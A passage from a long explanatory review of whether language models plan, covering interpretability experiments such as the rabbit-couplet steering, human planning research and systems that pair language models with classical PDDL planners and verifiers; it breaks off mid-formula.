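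The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the information in a world model, but it does not show that the agent uses this information to plan. A lookup table that covered every state and every goal would satisfy the theorem without looking ahead. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for many things, and that even a policy for choosing actions can count as containing one. In that broad sense, a language model that achieved a wide enough range of goals would have a world model. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether it uses that world model to plan.

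## Evidence from inside the models

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, with 5,120 entries in the open model Qwen3-32B. These numbers, called activations, carry information from one layer to the next. To find out whether a model has prepared for a later word, researchers can try to read that word from the activations, or they can change the activations and see whether the output changes.

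### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers usually read a model's activations with a probe, a small program that learns from examples to predict something, such as the last word of the next line, from the activations at one point. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the information was present, but the model may not have used it. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict the model's output many numbers ahead, but the task requires no planning.

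To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers intervene in one of three ways. They can suppress a feature, they can "patch" the network by copying in activations from a run on a different prompt, or they can "steer" it by adding a fixed set of numbers. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, steered models from one rhyme to another with

h′ = h + 1.5 × (average h for "pain" lines − average h for "sick" lines)

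Here h stands for the activations at one token in one layer. If changing h makes the model's next line end in "rain" instead of "trick", those activations helped determine the rhyme.

Interventions can put the network into a state that would never occur naturally, so a changed output shows that the activations can influence the result, but not that they normally do.

### The rabbit couplet

The best-known case comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

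Lindsey and colleagues expected to find improvisation, with the model looking for a rhyme only at the end. To check, they trained a second network to imitate parts of the first using 30 million features, many of which a person can interpret, and traced how the features affected one another:

1. At the end of the first line, features for rhyming sounds such as "it" and "eet" became active.
2. These activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.
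3. The "rabbit" features activated others that normally precede comparisons, which helped to produce the word "like".
4. At the end of the line, the "rabbit" features promoted the word itself.

The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features in Claude at the line break. The model tended to end the line with "habit" instead, and the middle changed to fit: "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also suppressed the features for both words and added a feature for "green" from another poem. This changed the last word when they did it at the line break, but not at other tokens.

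In a random sample of 25 poems, researchers added the feature for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" with the "green" feature added and "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit" with the "rabbit" feature added. In both cases, the model built a grammatical and fairly sensible line towards a word it would not otherwise have chosen.

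This is strong evidence that Claude used latent planning in these poems, but weaker evidence about how common such planning is. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some or because the model does not always plan. They say the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and describe their published cases as existence proofs.

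Anthropic repeated the experiment with a different tool on a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of the model to describe activations in English and another to turn the descriptions back into activations. At the line break, the description mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted the original and edited descriptions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time, producing lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The tool sometimes invents details, so the change in the rhyme is better evidence than the description.

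### The same test on open models

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot examine Claude's activations, so they have studied open models, whose parameters anyone can download. They have reached conflicting results, partly because they tested different models and partly because they tested for different things.

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes about as well as Claude's line. But features for "habit" affected the output only immediately before that word. One group of features for sounds and another for compulsion (as in "had to grab") apparently combined then to select it. A good rhyme is therefore not evidence of planning, even on the same prompt.

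Jacopin (2026) first reported in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that Anthropic's result held for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. A corrected version in July 2026 withdrew part of the claim. The interventions had worked at the last token before the rhyme, but further tests showed that they had no effect at the line break. By Nainani and colleagues' definition, this pattern looks like improvisation.

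Maar and colleagues drew a much more general conclusion from tests of 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, calling implicit planning a universal mechanism. Steering the models at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all of them. One version of Gemma 2 followed "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When the researchers steered it towards words that rhyme with "pain", the favoured ending became "enduring sun and rain".

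The last word of the first line sets the rhyme, so steering there may simply cause the network to process "brick" as if it rhymed with "pain". A model that did no planning and attended to this word only when producing the rhyme would respond the same way.

Maar and colleagues therefore added a second test. They removed the first line and the final rhyme, leaving "And stood for years, enduring every", and asked the model for the last word. If it chose a rhyme for "brick" more often than chance, the earlier words in the line must have been leading towards one. All the models passed, and the lines that researchers had steered towards a new rhyme led to it about as reliably as ordinary lines led to the original.

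This shows that the coming rhyme affects earlier words, but not necessarily from the start of the line. In the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, two attention heads (units that copy information between tokens) accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four examples. They mattered mainly towards the end of the line. Choosing "sun and" to prepare for "rain" requires looking only two or three words ahead.

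Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared reading with intervening on the same models. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets and found that the coming rhyme was readable at the line break, more clearly in larger models. They then patched 14 models. While a model processed "She felt a sudden sense of fright", for instance, they replaced its activations at one token with those from the same line ending in "fear". One patched model continued, "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often patching every layer at a token produced the substituted rhyme, for six of the models:

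| Model | Patch at the last word of the first line | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Gemma 3 27B was the only model that relied on information stored at the line break. Around layer 30 of 62, the influence on the rhyme moved from the last word to the line break, and five attention heads carried most of it. The other models depended on the rhyme word itself throughout, even where a probe could read the rhyme at the line break. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, but Maar and colleagues had found the same result in Gemma 3 27B with different prompts. Maar and colleagues found one other clear case, Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test.

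These results do not prove that the other models improvise. A model could refer back to "fright" before writing each word of the second line and choose every word to set up the rhyme. Ma and Rui's experiment shows where the information is located, but not how early the model uses it.

Representing a sound also differs from representing a word. The first line fixes the rhyme sound, so a trace of that sound at the line break partly reflects text the model has already processed. "Rabbit" is one of several words that would fit, so settling on it early means choosing among them. The Anthropic experiments changed particular words, whereas most work on open models changed only the rhyme sound.

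### Does planning grow with model size?

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning over a much shorter distance. A model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an" because the next word will be "accountant", so the choice of article depends on a noun the model has not yet written.

They tested five Qwen3 models. Those with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a". The models' accuracy in cases that called for "an" rose steadily with size, to more than 80% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and suppressing such features made "an" less likely. When the middle-sized models got the article wrong, making the features five times stronger often helped. Neither change had much effect on "a", which the models wrote by default.

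A second task used sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The smaller models could work out that one dog remained, but they didn't use that answer when choosing the verb and still wrote "are" before "1".

The results on couplets were less favourable. Hanna and Ameisen steered the models by replacing the features for one rhyme sound with those for another, and the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words before the rhyme did little to set it up. A steered model was just as likely to reach the new rhyme from the words of the original line as from the words it had written under steering. The models mostly seemed to write without preparing for the rhyme until they were near the end of the line, then take the sound from the first line. The exceptions were short phrases such as "in the night", which larger models sometimes prepared for.

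This seems to contradict Maar and colleagues, who included Qwen3 models and found that the middle of the line led towards the rhyme. But Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering the model while it chose the last word, so a strong push towards the new rhyme could have hidden a small contribution from the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which makes small contributions easier to detect. Both results would make sense if the models prepare for their rhymes weakly and late.

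Size matters within a model family. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, a probe at the line break was 11 percentage points more accurate than one at the following word. In the largest, the difference was 38 points. But size alone does not explain which models use the line break, since a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters uses it and a Llama model with 70 billion does not.

Training also affects planning. Maar and colleagues found stronger planning in models with extra training to follow instructions. Nainani and colleagues compared Gemma-2-2B with and without this training on programming tasks that the instruction-trained version could solve. The other version also solved the tasks that needed only improvisation, but it did worse on those that involved planning.

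Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard for a network to learn, so a network learns it only after simpler methods stop improving its predictions, and learns it separately for each common task. Internal evidence from Gemma 2 9B supports the claim about separate learning, because the attention heads that carried the rhyme contributed little when the model had to choose between "a" and "an" in answers to questions. The models seem to have acquired several narrow ways of preparing for a later word rather than one general planner for both poems and grammar.

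### From words to actions

Claude's couplet is goal-directed, because the model settled on an ending and chose earlier words that would lead to it. This counts against the view that a next-token predictor can only react to what it has already written. But a couplet is an easy planning problem, because a writer can steer almost any sentence towards "rabbit", and hardly any word in the middle makes that ending impossible.

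Planning tasks can require more than representing a goal. In the three-block task, a model could represent the goal "B on C" perfectly and stack B too early because of it. To avoid this mistake, it has to represent how the action would affect the other subgoal and use that to choose what to do. None of the rhyming studies tested for this. Lindsey and colleagues showed that Claude represented two possible endings, but not that it worked out where each would lead and compared the results.

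Writing code is a little closer to a planning task, because an early choice can rule out a correct program. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 short programming problems. In one, Gemma-2-2B had to sort a list by the second item of each entry, which requires the index 1 because Python counts from zero. The correct code begins "sorted(marks,", and the comma is needed only because a sorting rule containing the 1 comes next. A feature for "1" was already active at "sorted". When the researchers suppressed it, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

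Another example from Nainani and colleagues is harder to accept. The model had to compute a tetrahedral number, and its formula contained the factor (n+2). They trace the plan for that "2" to a feature in the network's first layer, at the word "find" in the prompt. The network can hardly have worked out a formula that early. The feature may do something else that the formula depends on, in which case a feature can meet their criteria without being a plan.

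The experiments on Blocksworld itself are older and more limited. *Unlocking the Future* (2024) studied two 7-billion-parameter models, but gave them extra training on the task and had them fill in the steps of a known plan instead of producing one from scratch.

### How many steps ahead?

The star-graph puzzle, in which a model must find the arm that leads to a given goal, allows researchers to count the steps of internal lookahead. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, asked only for the first step along the arm and allowed no intermediate tokens. They trained each model on a single arm length, so that it could not build up from easier cases:

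| Model | Greatest number of steps with results better than chance |
|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, given examples in the prompt | 7 |

Even the small network avoided the complete failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan had reported. But an enormous increase in size added only a few steps, even though a model only had to do slightly better than chance to pass.

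The limit seems to come more from training than from what the networks can do. Language models that had learned from five-step puzzles could solve some eight-step puzzles, but training directly on six, seven or eight steps taught them nothing. In earlier work by Saparov and colleagues, small transformers managed at least 15 steps when their training also included easier puzzles. Models that Xu, Jettkant and Ruis trained to write out the path backwards solved 20-step puzzles after only 20 training updates.

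Internal lookahead also appears short while a model writes intermediate tokens. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used probes to predict the final answer from the model's activations at each earlier point in the text. When the task was to say whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times, the probe did no better than guessing until the model had counted the last digit, and then its accuracy jumped above 90%. On easier tasks the probe could sometimes predict the answer early, but not reliably. The models seem to compute the answer as they write, as the complexity results on intermediate tokens suggest. However, counting involves no choice between actions, so this task measures how far ahead the models compute rather than how well they plan.

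### Knowing the better move

Agents that move around a grid have to choose their moves. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model GPT-OSS-20B on mazes that it could see in full. Probes recovered a rough map and some sequences of several moves from the model's activations. The activations held more information about the general layout and later moves before the model wrote its intermediate tokens, and more about the next move afterwards. Probes can detect information that a model doesn't use, so these results do not establish that the model used the longer sequences.

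The plans an agent writes down may also affect its activations only briefly. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) reports that, in simulated household tasks, the trace of a plan was about a quarter as strong at the agent's second action as at its first. Even when the trace is weak, an agent can still consult the plan if it remains in the text.

The most direct evidence about choosing between actions comes from Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*. Their agents had to cross a five-by-five grid in at most 24 moves while seeing only the neighbouring squares. The researchers trained a probe to estimate how far the agent would be from the goal after each possible move, given the obstacles it had found so far. They then compared the move that the probe ranked highest with the one the model preferred:

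| Model | Probe right, model wrong | Model right, probe wrong | Mazes solved, before and after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.3% | 1.8% | 14% → 30% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 0.1% | 58% → 64% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 34.2% | 0.2% | 59% → 68% |

In at least a third of positions, the activations contained enough information to pick the best move, but the model's output favoured a worse one. The probe also did well where the agent had to go around an obstacle, so it was not just picking the move that pointed towards the goal. Agents often went back and forth between the same squares while their activations indicated a way out.

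Changing the activations along the probe's direction had little consistent effect on the model's choice. Luo and colleagues also measured how activations naturally change when a move becomes better or worse, for instance when a free square becomes blocked. Adding that change instead worked better and produced the improvements in the last column. On a simulated shopping site, the same method raised the larger Qwen model's average score from 0.358 to 0.452.

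The experiment shows that these models could represent which action was better and still not take it. A model that makes a bad move may therefore have the information for a good one, and a successful probe is poor evidence of planning. The improvement does not show that the models were planning all along, because the researchers used an outside probe, trained on correct distances, to decide which move to encourage. On the grid, their program also replaced moves into known obstacles with the best legal move, which may account for some of the gain.

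## How people plan, and what the comparison shows

Sceptics say that language models rebuild plans from memory, and that this is not planning. One reply is that people also reuse what worked before, look only a few steps ahead and struggle with unfamiliar wording. If these habits show that a model cannot plan, they should show the same about people. But people clearly can plan, so on this view the sceptics' test must be wrong.

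The reply refutes the claim that taking plans from memory rules out planning. But a sceptic can still make a narrower claim, that models only retrieve plans, while people can also work one out when memory fails. Judging that claim requires knowing what people do besides remembering.

### Memory in expert decisions

Fire commanders often have less than a minute to decide, and they seem to rely mostly on recognition. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 experienced firefighters about a difficult incident each had handled. They identified 156 points at which a commander could have acted differently. At over 80% of these points, the commander recognised a typical situation and took the typical action. They found evidence of commanders comparing two or more options at fewer than 12%.

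According to a first-person account of the study, published by the USDA Forest Service, the commanders at first denied making any decisions and said they followed procedures. In fact, one option came to mind quickly, and they evaluated it before acting. In the theory Klein built on these interviews, the commander imagines carrying out the option and changes it if it would go wrong. This is a form of lookahead, even with only one option.

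Interviews are weak evidence about mental processes, as Klein and colleagues accept. But their interviewers asked about deliberate comparison first and considered other explanations only when they found no sign of it, so the questions probably didn't create the result.

Chess players also depend on stored patterns. In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud, and found that grandmasters looked hardly any further ahead than weaker players but considered better moves from the start. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. With positions from real games, a master placed about 16 of some 24 pieces correctly and a beginner about 4. The master did no better than the beginner when the pieces were arranged at random. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice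 in Chess Players* summarises the chunking theory that grew out of this work. The theory holds that experts remember typical groups of pieces together with moves that suit them, which sounds a lot like approximate retrieval.

### How far ahead people look

Chess is too complex for precise measurements of how far people look ahead. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a simpler game, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board and try to get four in a row. They fitted a program to each person's moves. The program searches a tree of continuations, drops unpromising branches and sometimes overlooks part of the position. Planning depth is the length of the best line of play in that tree.

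Thirty people played against computer opponents in five sessions. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and they overlooked less. Their average rating rose by 90 points, of which the researchers attribute 36 to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. Depth also increased with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile version. Most of the depth estimates were between four and six moves. They probably overstate how far ahead people plan in detail, because the program plans its later moves only loosely.

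Better players were also better at remembering the features that matter in the game. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that better memory lets them evaluate more positions in the same time and so search deeper. If so, pattern memory supports lookahead instead of replacing it.

People search much less in a game they have never played. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, had 302 people play single rounds of unfamiliar board games, mostly variations on tic-tac-toe. A program that looked one move ahead explained their moves best in 37 of 41 games, beating one that looked about five moves ahead. But people can search further when they have to. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, volunteers faced problems that required looking from one to eight steps ahead, and their initial plans generally looked as far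 ahead as each problem needed.

People sometimes stop considering a sequence of moves because it includes a large loss, even when a larger gain follows. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, had 46 volunteers plan two to eight moves between six boxes on a screen. Each box led to two others, and each move won or lost points. Some moves lost many points but made it possible to gain 140. In one group the large loss was only 70, so taking it to reach the gain left a volunteer 70 points ahead. The volunteers still tended to avoid it in longer sequences.

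A program that evaluated every sequence to its end predicted 77% of the choices, compared with 50% for guessing, so people were looking ahead. The best program, which predicted 91%, was more likely to abandon a sequence after a large loss than after other moves. Based on its estimates, 40 of the 46 volunteers had the same tendency. They did this even when it lost them points. Simply giving losses more weight did not explain the choices as well.

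Memory also interfered with planning. Players lost 20 points by entering one box, which was worthwhile only if they had another move left. On their last move, the right choice required almost no planning, because the alternative was to gain 20 points. People still chose the losing box about 40% of the time, apparently because it had often led to a reward before.

### Simplified pictures of a task

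People also save effort by leaving things out. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that a person facing a maze considers only some of the obstacles, and chooses which ones to consider so as to maximise

value = U(plan) − number of obstacles considered

U(plan) measures how well a plan works in the real maze if the person made it as if the other obstacles did not exist. Ignoring an obstacle that blocks the route makes the plan worse, while including an irrelevant one only adds effort.

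In the first experiment, 161 people each solved 12 mazes with seven obstacles. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The formula predicted these ratings, but people might just have noticed whatever lay near their path. In another experiment, 78 people solved mazes in which some important obstacles were far from the best route. The obstacles disappeared before the person started to move, and afterwards the person had to say which of two obstacles had been in the maze. The formula predicted their accuracy and contributed more to the predictions than any of ten alternatives, including distance-based and visual cues.

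These experiments measure memory of obstacles, not planning itself, and do not explain how people find a good simplification without first solving the maze. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people start with very little in their simulation and add an object when the simulation is about to run into it.

Simplifying a task requires some understanding of which details affect the outcome, so a person can ignore most of a problem and still be planning. The same may be true of a language model, but these experiments tested only people.

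### Reusing an old plan

Artificial intelligence has long had programs that combine memory with reasoning in a similar way. Case-based planning starts from an old plan instead of an empty one. A famous example is CHEF, which Kristian Hammond described in 1986. It plans Chinese dishes:

1. Retrieve. Given a request for a stir-fry with beef and broccoli, CHEF finds its recipe for beef with green beans.
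2. Adapt. It replaces the beans with broccoli and adds a step for chopping it.
3. Simulate. It works through the recipe using rules about cooking, and finds that the broccoli would turn out soggy.
4. Repair. It traces the problem to liquid from the beef and changes the recipe to cook the two separately.
5. Store. It saves the new recipe with a record of the problem it avoids. When it later has to cook chicken with snow peas, it expects the same trouble and starts from the repaired recipe.

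CHEF takes most of the finished recipe from memory, but it also works out what the altered recipe would do, finds the conflict and removes it.

Sceptics don't object to this kind of reuse. One of them, Kambhampati, published a theory of plan modification and reuse with James Hendler in 1992. Valmeekam and colleagues compare case-based planning to a system in which GPT-4 drafts a plan and a conventional planner repairs it. In this comparison, GPT-4's draft serves as the old case, and the planner's repair is the part that most resembles planning.

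Bernhard Nebel and Jana Koehler proved in 1995 that adapting an old plan can, in the worst case, be as hard as making a new one. Any planning task can be extended with a key and an action that uses the key to achieve the whole goal at once. If the initial state includes the key, the plan has one step. Removing the key changes only one fact, but it makes the old plan useless and leaves the planner with the original problem. A method that could always adapt old plans quickly could therefore solve every planning task quickly. Nebel and Koehler also showed that the problem can become even harder if the planner must keep as much of the old plan as possible, and that finding a suitable old plan can itself be a bottleneck.

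Reusing old plans still saves time in many ordinary cases, but the proof weakens the claim that retrieval alone explains success. If a model reliably solves new tasks whose subgoals interfere, its memory of similar tasks does not explain how it adapts the old plans to the new tasks.

### The same puzzle in different words

The retrieval argument relies on the fact that renaming makes no difference to a classical planner. It makes a large difference to people. Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991), in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, studied versions of the three-disk Tower of Hanoi that have exactly the same states and moves as the original but a different story:

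| Disks on pegs | Monsters passing globes | Monsters changing globes |
|---|---|---|
| Move one disk at a time | Pass one globe at a time | Change the size of one globe at a time |
| Move only the smallest disk on a peg | Pass only the larger globe if a monster holds two | If two globes are the same size, change only the one that the larger monster holds |
| Never put a disk on a smaller one | Never pass a globe to a monster holding a larger one | Never make a globe the same size as a larger monster's globe |

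Changing globes took people about twice as long as passing them. In a wider set of puzzles with the same structure, the hardest took up to 16 times as long as the ordinary version with disks. People spent most of this time making slow moves that left them as far from the goal as when they started. Then they finished quickly, planning moves in pairs. Kotovsky and Kushmerick attribute this to limited working memory. At first, remembering the rules and imagining the sizes used so much of it that people could not plan even two moves ahead.

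People did not readily see that the puzzles were the same, either. In *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000), practice on a version about moving objects did not help people on their first attempt at a version about changing sizes, and the benefit appeared only by the third attempt. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, regularly recognised four planning domains disguised with random strings, though it had probably seen far more examples of them.

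Seeing and moving the pieces helps people plan. *Thinking With a Mouse* reports that people who manipulated the monster puzzle on a screen solved it in half the time of those using pencil and paper. GPT-4 also planned better when the examples in its prompt regularly restated the position. Wording affects how well models do on many kinds of problems, too. *Same Task, Different Statement* (2026) found that the accuracy of eight language models differed greatly between equivalent versions of the same problems.

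These results support the doubts about renaming tests, but the comparison with people has limits. The monster stories change what a person has to imagine, while Mystery Blocksworld changes only the words. Limited memory is also a weaker explanation for a language model's failures, because the model has the rules in its prompt throughout and can write down each state.

People in the monster experiments had some help, because whenever they made an illegal move, they had to take it back and reread the rule they had broken. In one of Valmeekam and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 got similar help from a verifier. It repaired 41 of 50 failed plans in ordinary Blocksworld but only 5 of 50 in the Mystery version, so the disguise did more than slow GPT-4 down.

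### People and models on the same tasks

In the best-known human baseline, Valmeekam and colleagues gave 50 people one Blocksworld task each, drawn at random from the 600 they used for GPT-4, after showing them the same rules and a solved example. Thirty-nine people (78%) wrote a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible, although nobody had asked for that. With only 50 participants, the true success rate could plausibly lie between about 65% and 87%.

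GPT-4 solved about a third of the tasks, which Valmeekam and colleagues took as confirmation that language models could not plan alone even in a simple domain. A year later, o1-preview solved nearly all of the same tasks. If doing worse than people was evidence that GPT-4 could not plan, doing better than people should be evidence that o1-preview can. Neither comparison shows how the models produced their plans. Eleven of the 50 people failed on tasks with at most five blocks, and it is more sensible to conclude that they made mistakes than that they could not plan.

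People did better in several tests where the situation was less clear:

- In *Haunted House*, a text game, players have to escape from nine rooms while avoiding a ghost. Of 98 people, 31.6% succeeded, while seven language models succeeded once in 140 attempts.
- PPC Land's *MIT researchers expose major gaps in AI world understanding* reports a 2025 comparison of 517 people with Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People did better at learning how small interactive worlds work, including at planning in them.
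- *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) compared 124 people with o1-preview on a task that required persuading someone by revealing the right facts. People did better when the other player's knowledge and preferences were hidden, and o1-preview did better when the game revealed them.

The persuasion result suggests that o1-preview could choose the right facts once it had the information, but was worse at finding out what it needed to know. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, before the rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3, where players also have to work out the situation for themselves.

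### Noticing and repairing failures

The strongest case for a difference between people and the older models is that people are often good at noticing when a remembered plan doesn't work. In a second experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues showed 48 people a plan that GPT-4 had suggested. Three people wrongly accepted a faulty plan. If GPT-4's suggestions were as unreliable as its other Blocksworld plans, about 30 of the 48 people saw a faulty one, and roughly one in ten of those 30 accepted it. GPT-4 accepted about 19% of invalid plans. People who saw a suggestion were not measurably faster or more accurate than a group that worked alone.

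The evidence on reasoning models is mixed. In the turn-by-turn sliding-tile test by Schepanowski and Ling, GPT-5-mini usually avoided the loops that ended most other models' runs, but in 68% of its runs it made the maximum 50 legal moves without solving the puzzle. People also wander at first in the monster puzzles. To reproduce people's behaviour, Kotovsky and Kushmerick had to give their program a memory of recent positions, which kept it from going in circles. The language models had to do the sliding-tile test without this kind of memory, which people normally have.

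ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence that recent models can recover from failure, because a player who doesn't know the rules has to try things and revise wrong guesses. Epoch AI's card-game tests found no improvement in learning during play, which is evidence against this, though they used slightly older models.

Several useful comparisons are missing, including a human baseline for Mystery Blocksworld. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) notes a similar gap in a study by Duchnowski and colleagues, who reworded three hard optimisation problems for language models but did not test people. A fair experiment would give people and current models the same unfamiliar domain and the same chances to take notes and correct illegal moves.

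It would also help to test repair directly by giving both groups a plan with one planted fault, such as a step that undoes an earlier subgoal, and asking them to change as little as possible. *PlanBench* already includes tests of plan reuse and of replanning after an unexpected change, so much of the material exists. If a model fixed such faults as reliably in a new vocabulary as in a familiar one, it would be doing what CHEF does after retrieval. The sceptics' description would fit much better if the model could only replace the whole plan with another familiar one.

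## Systems that join language models to planners

CHEF joined a memory of old recipes to rules for testing and repairing them. Since 2023, researchers have joined language models to classical planners and verifiers in a similar way. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a model can help with planning like this without doing any planning itself. Whether they are right depends on which part of the work the model does:

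| Role of the language model | What it writes | What the other software does |
|---|---|---|
| Translator | The initial state and goal of one task | Finds a plan |
| Model builder | The actions of a domain, with their preconditions and effects | Finds plans, once people have corrected the draft |
| Proposer | Whole candidate plans | Checks each candidate and reports errors |
| Programmer | Part of a search program, or a program that solves a whole domain | Runs the code on each task |

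### Translating a task into PDDL

A classical planner needs its task in exact PDDL, which few people can write. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, had GPT-4 write it for them:

1. A person writes the domain file and supplies one example task in both English and PDDL.
2. GPT-4 reads a new task in English and writes the PDDL task file.
3. Fast Downward, the classical planner, searches for a plan for up to 200 seconds.
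4. GPT-4 puts the plan into English.

They tried this on 20 tasks in each of seven domains. For comparison, GPT-4 also wrote plans on its own, after seeing an example plan:

| Domain | GPT-4 alone, valid plans | LLM+P, valid plans | LLM+P, optimal plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barman (mix cocktails) | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| Blocksworld | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| Floortile (paint a pattern) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
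| Grippers (carry objects between rooms) | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| Storage (move crates) | 25% | 85% | 85% |
| Termes (build towers) | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Tyreworld (change tires) | 15% | 90% | 10% |

GPT-4 found valid plans for 24 of the 140 tasks alone and 97 with the planner. Without the example task, LLM+P solved no tasks. In one such attempt, GPT-4 used a fact that the domain file did not define and failed to state that one of the blocks was on the table.

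Most of the remaining failures came from incomplete task files. In Floortile, for instance, GPT-4 did not list which tiles were connected, so the robots could not move. An omission like this is easy to notice because the planner finds no plan. A file that describes the wrong task is more dangerous. If GPT-4 wrote the goal of the three-block task upside down, as B on A and C on B, the planner would return a valid plan for the wrong tower. VAL would accept it, because VAL checks the plan against the file, not against what the person wanted.

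Newer models rarely make syntax errors, but they still make errors of meaning. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models from 2025 on 90 goals, mostly written by people who had never used PDDL. The models handled 92% to 96% of the goals correctly, and only one of the 540 answers had invalid syntax. Forty-five of the goals were impossible to express in the domain provided, and the right response was to say so, but each model wrote a PDDL goal for two to four of them.

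This task was also easier than LLM+P's, since the models had to translate only the goal. When Monti and colleagues had GPT-5-mini describe whole corridor puzzles for a planner, it made syntax errors only 7 times in 320 runs but often got the length of the corridor wrong.

### Drafting the rules of a domain

LLM+P still needs an expert to write the domain file. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023), Lin Guan, Kambhampati and colleagues gave part of this job to a language model. The model drafts the preconditions and effects of each action, people and checking tools correct the draft, and a classical planner uses the result. Kambhampati and colleagues compare the model's role to that of the "knowledge engineer" in older AI systems, and note that people have to step in only once per domain.

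Those corrections matter, because a single missing precondition can make a plan meaningless. Suppose that a draft for Blocksworld leaves out the rule that the hand can pick up a block only if it is clear. The three-block task then has a four-step solution:

1. Pick up B.
2. Stack B on C.
3. Pick up A.
4. Stack A on B.

C is sitting on A throughout, so the blocks end up in a circle, with A on B, B on C and C on A. An optimal planner would choose this plan over the correct six-step one because it is shorter, and VAL would accept it if given the same faulty file. A planner's guarantees apply to the domain as described, which may differ from the real one.

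Domain descriptions written by language models have done badly in tests when left uncorrected. In *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning*, Mendez-Mendez (2025) had three small, fast models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini) write descriptions for robot tasks such as packing boxes onto a small surface. Planning with these descriptions went poorly in every case. Some descriptions left out the need to avoid collisions, and some gave an initial state in which the goal was already true. The models had only one example to work from, and larger models might do better.

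### Proposing plans to a verifier

In the arrangement that Kambhampati and colleagues call LLM-Modulo, the language model proposes the plans:

1. The model reads the task and writes a candidate plan.
2. A set of critics examines it. "Hard" critics check correctness, as VAL does for PDDL, while "soft" critics judge matters such as style and may be language models themselves.
3. If a hard critic rejects the plan, a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt. This may say only that the plan is wrong, or it may list every error.
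4. The model tries again, until the hard critics accept a plan or a limit on rounds is reached.

No plan leaves the loop without passing the hard critics, so the loop is sound, but its completeness depends on the model's proposals. If the model has a probability p of proposing a valid plan in each round, and the rounds are independent, its chance of success within k rounds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

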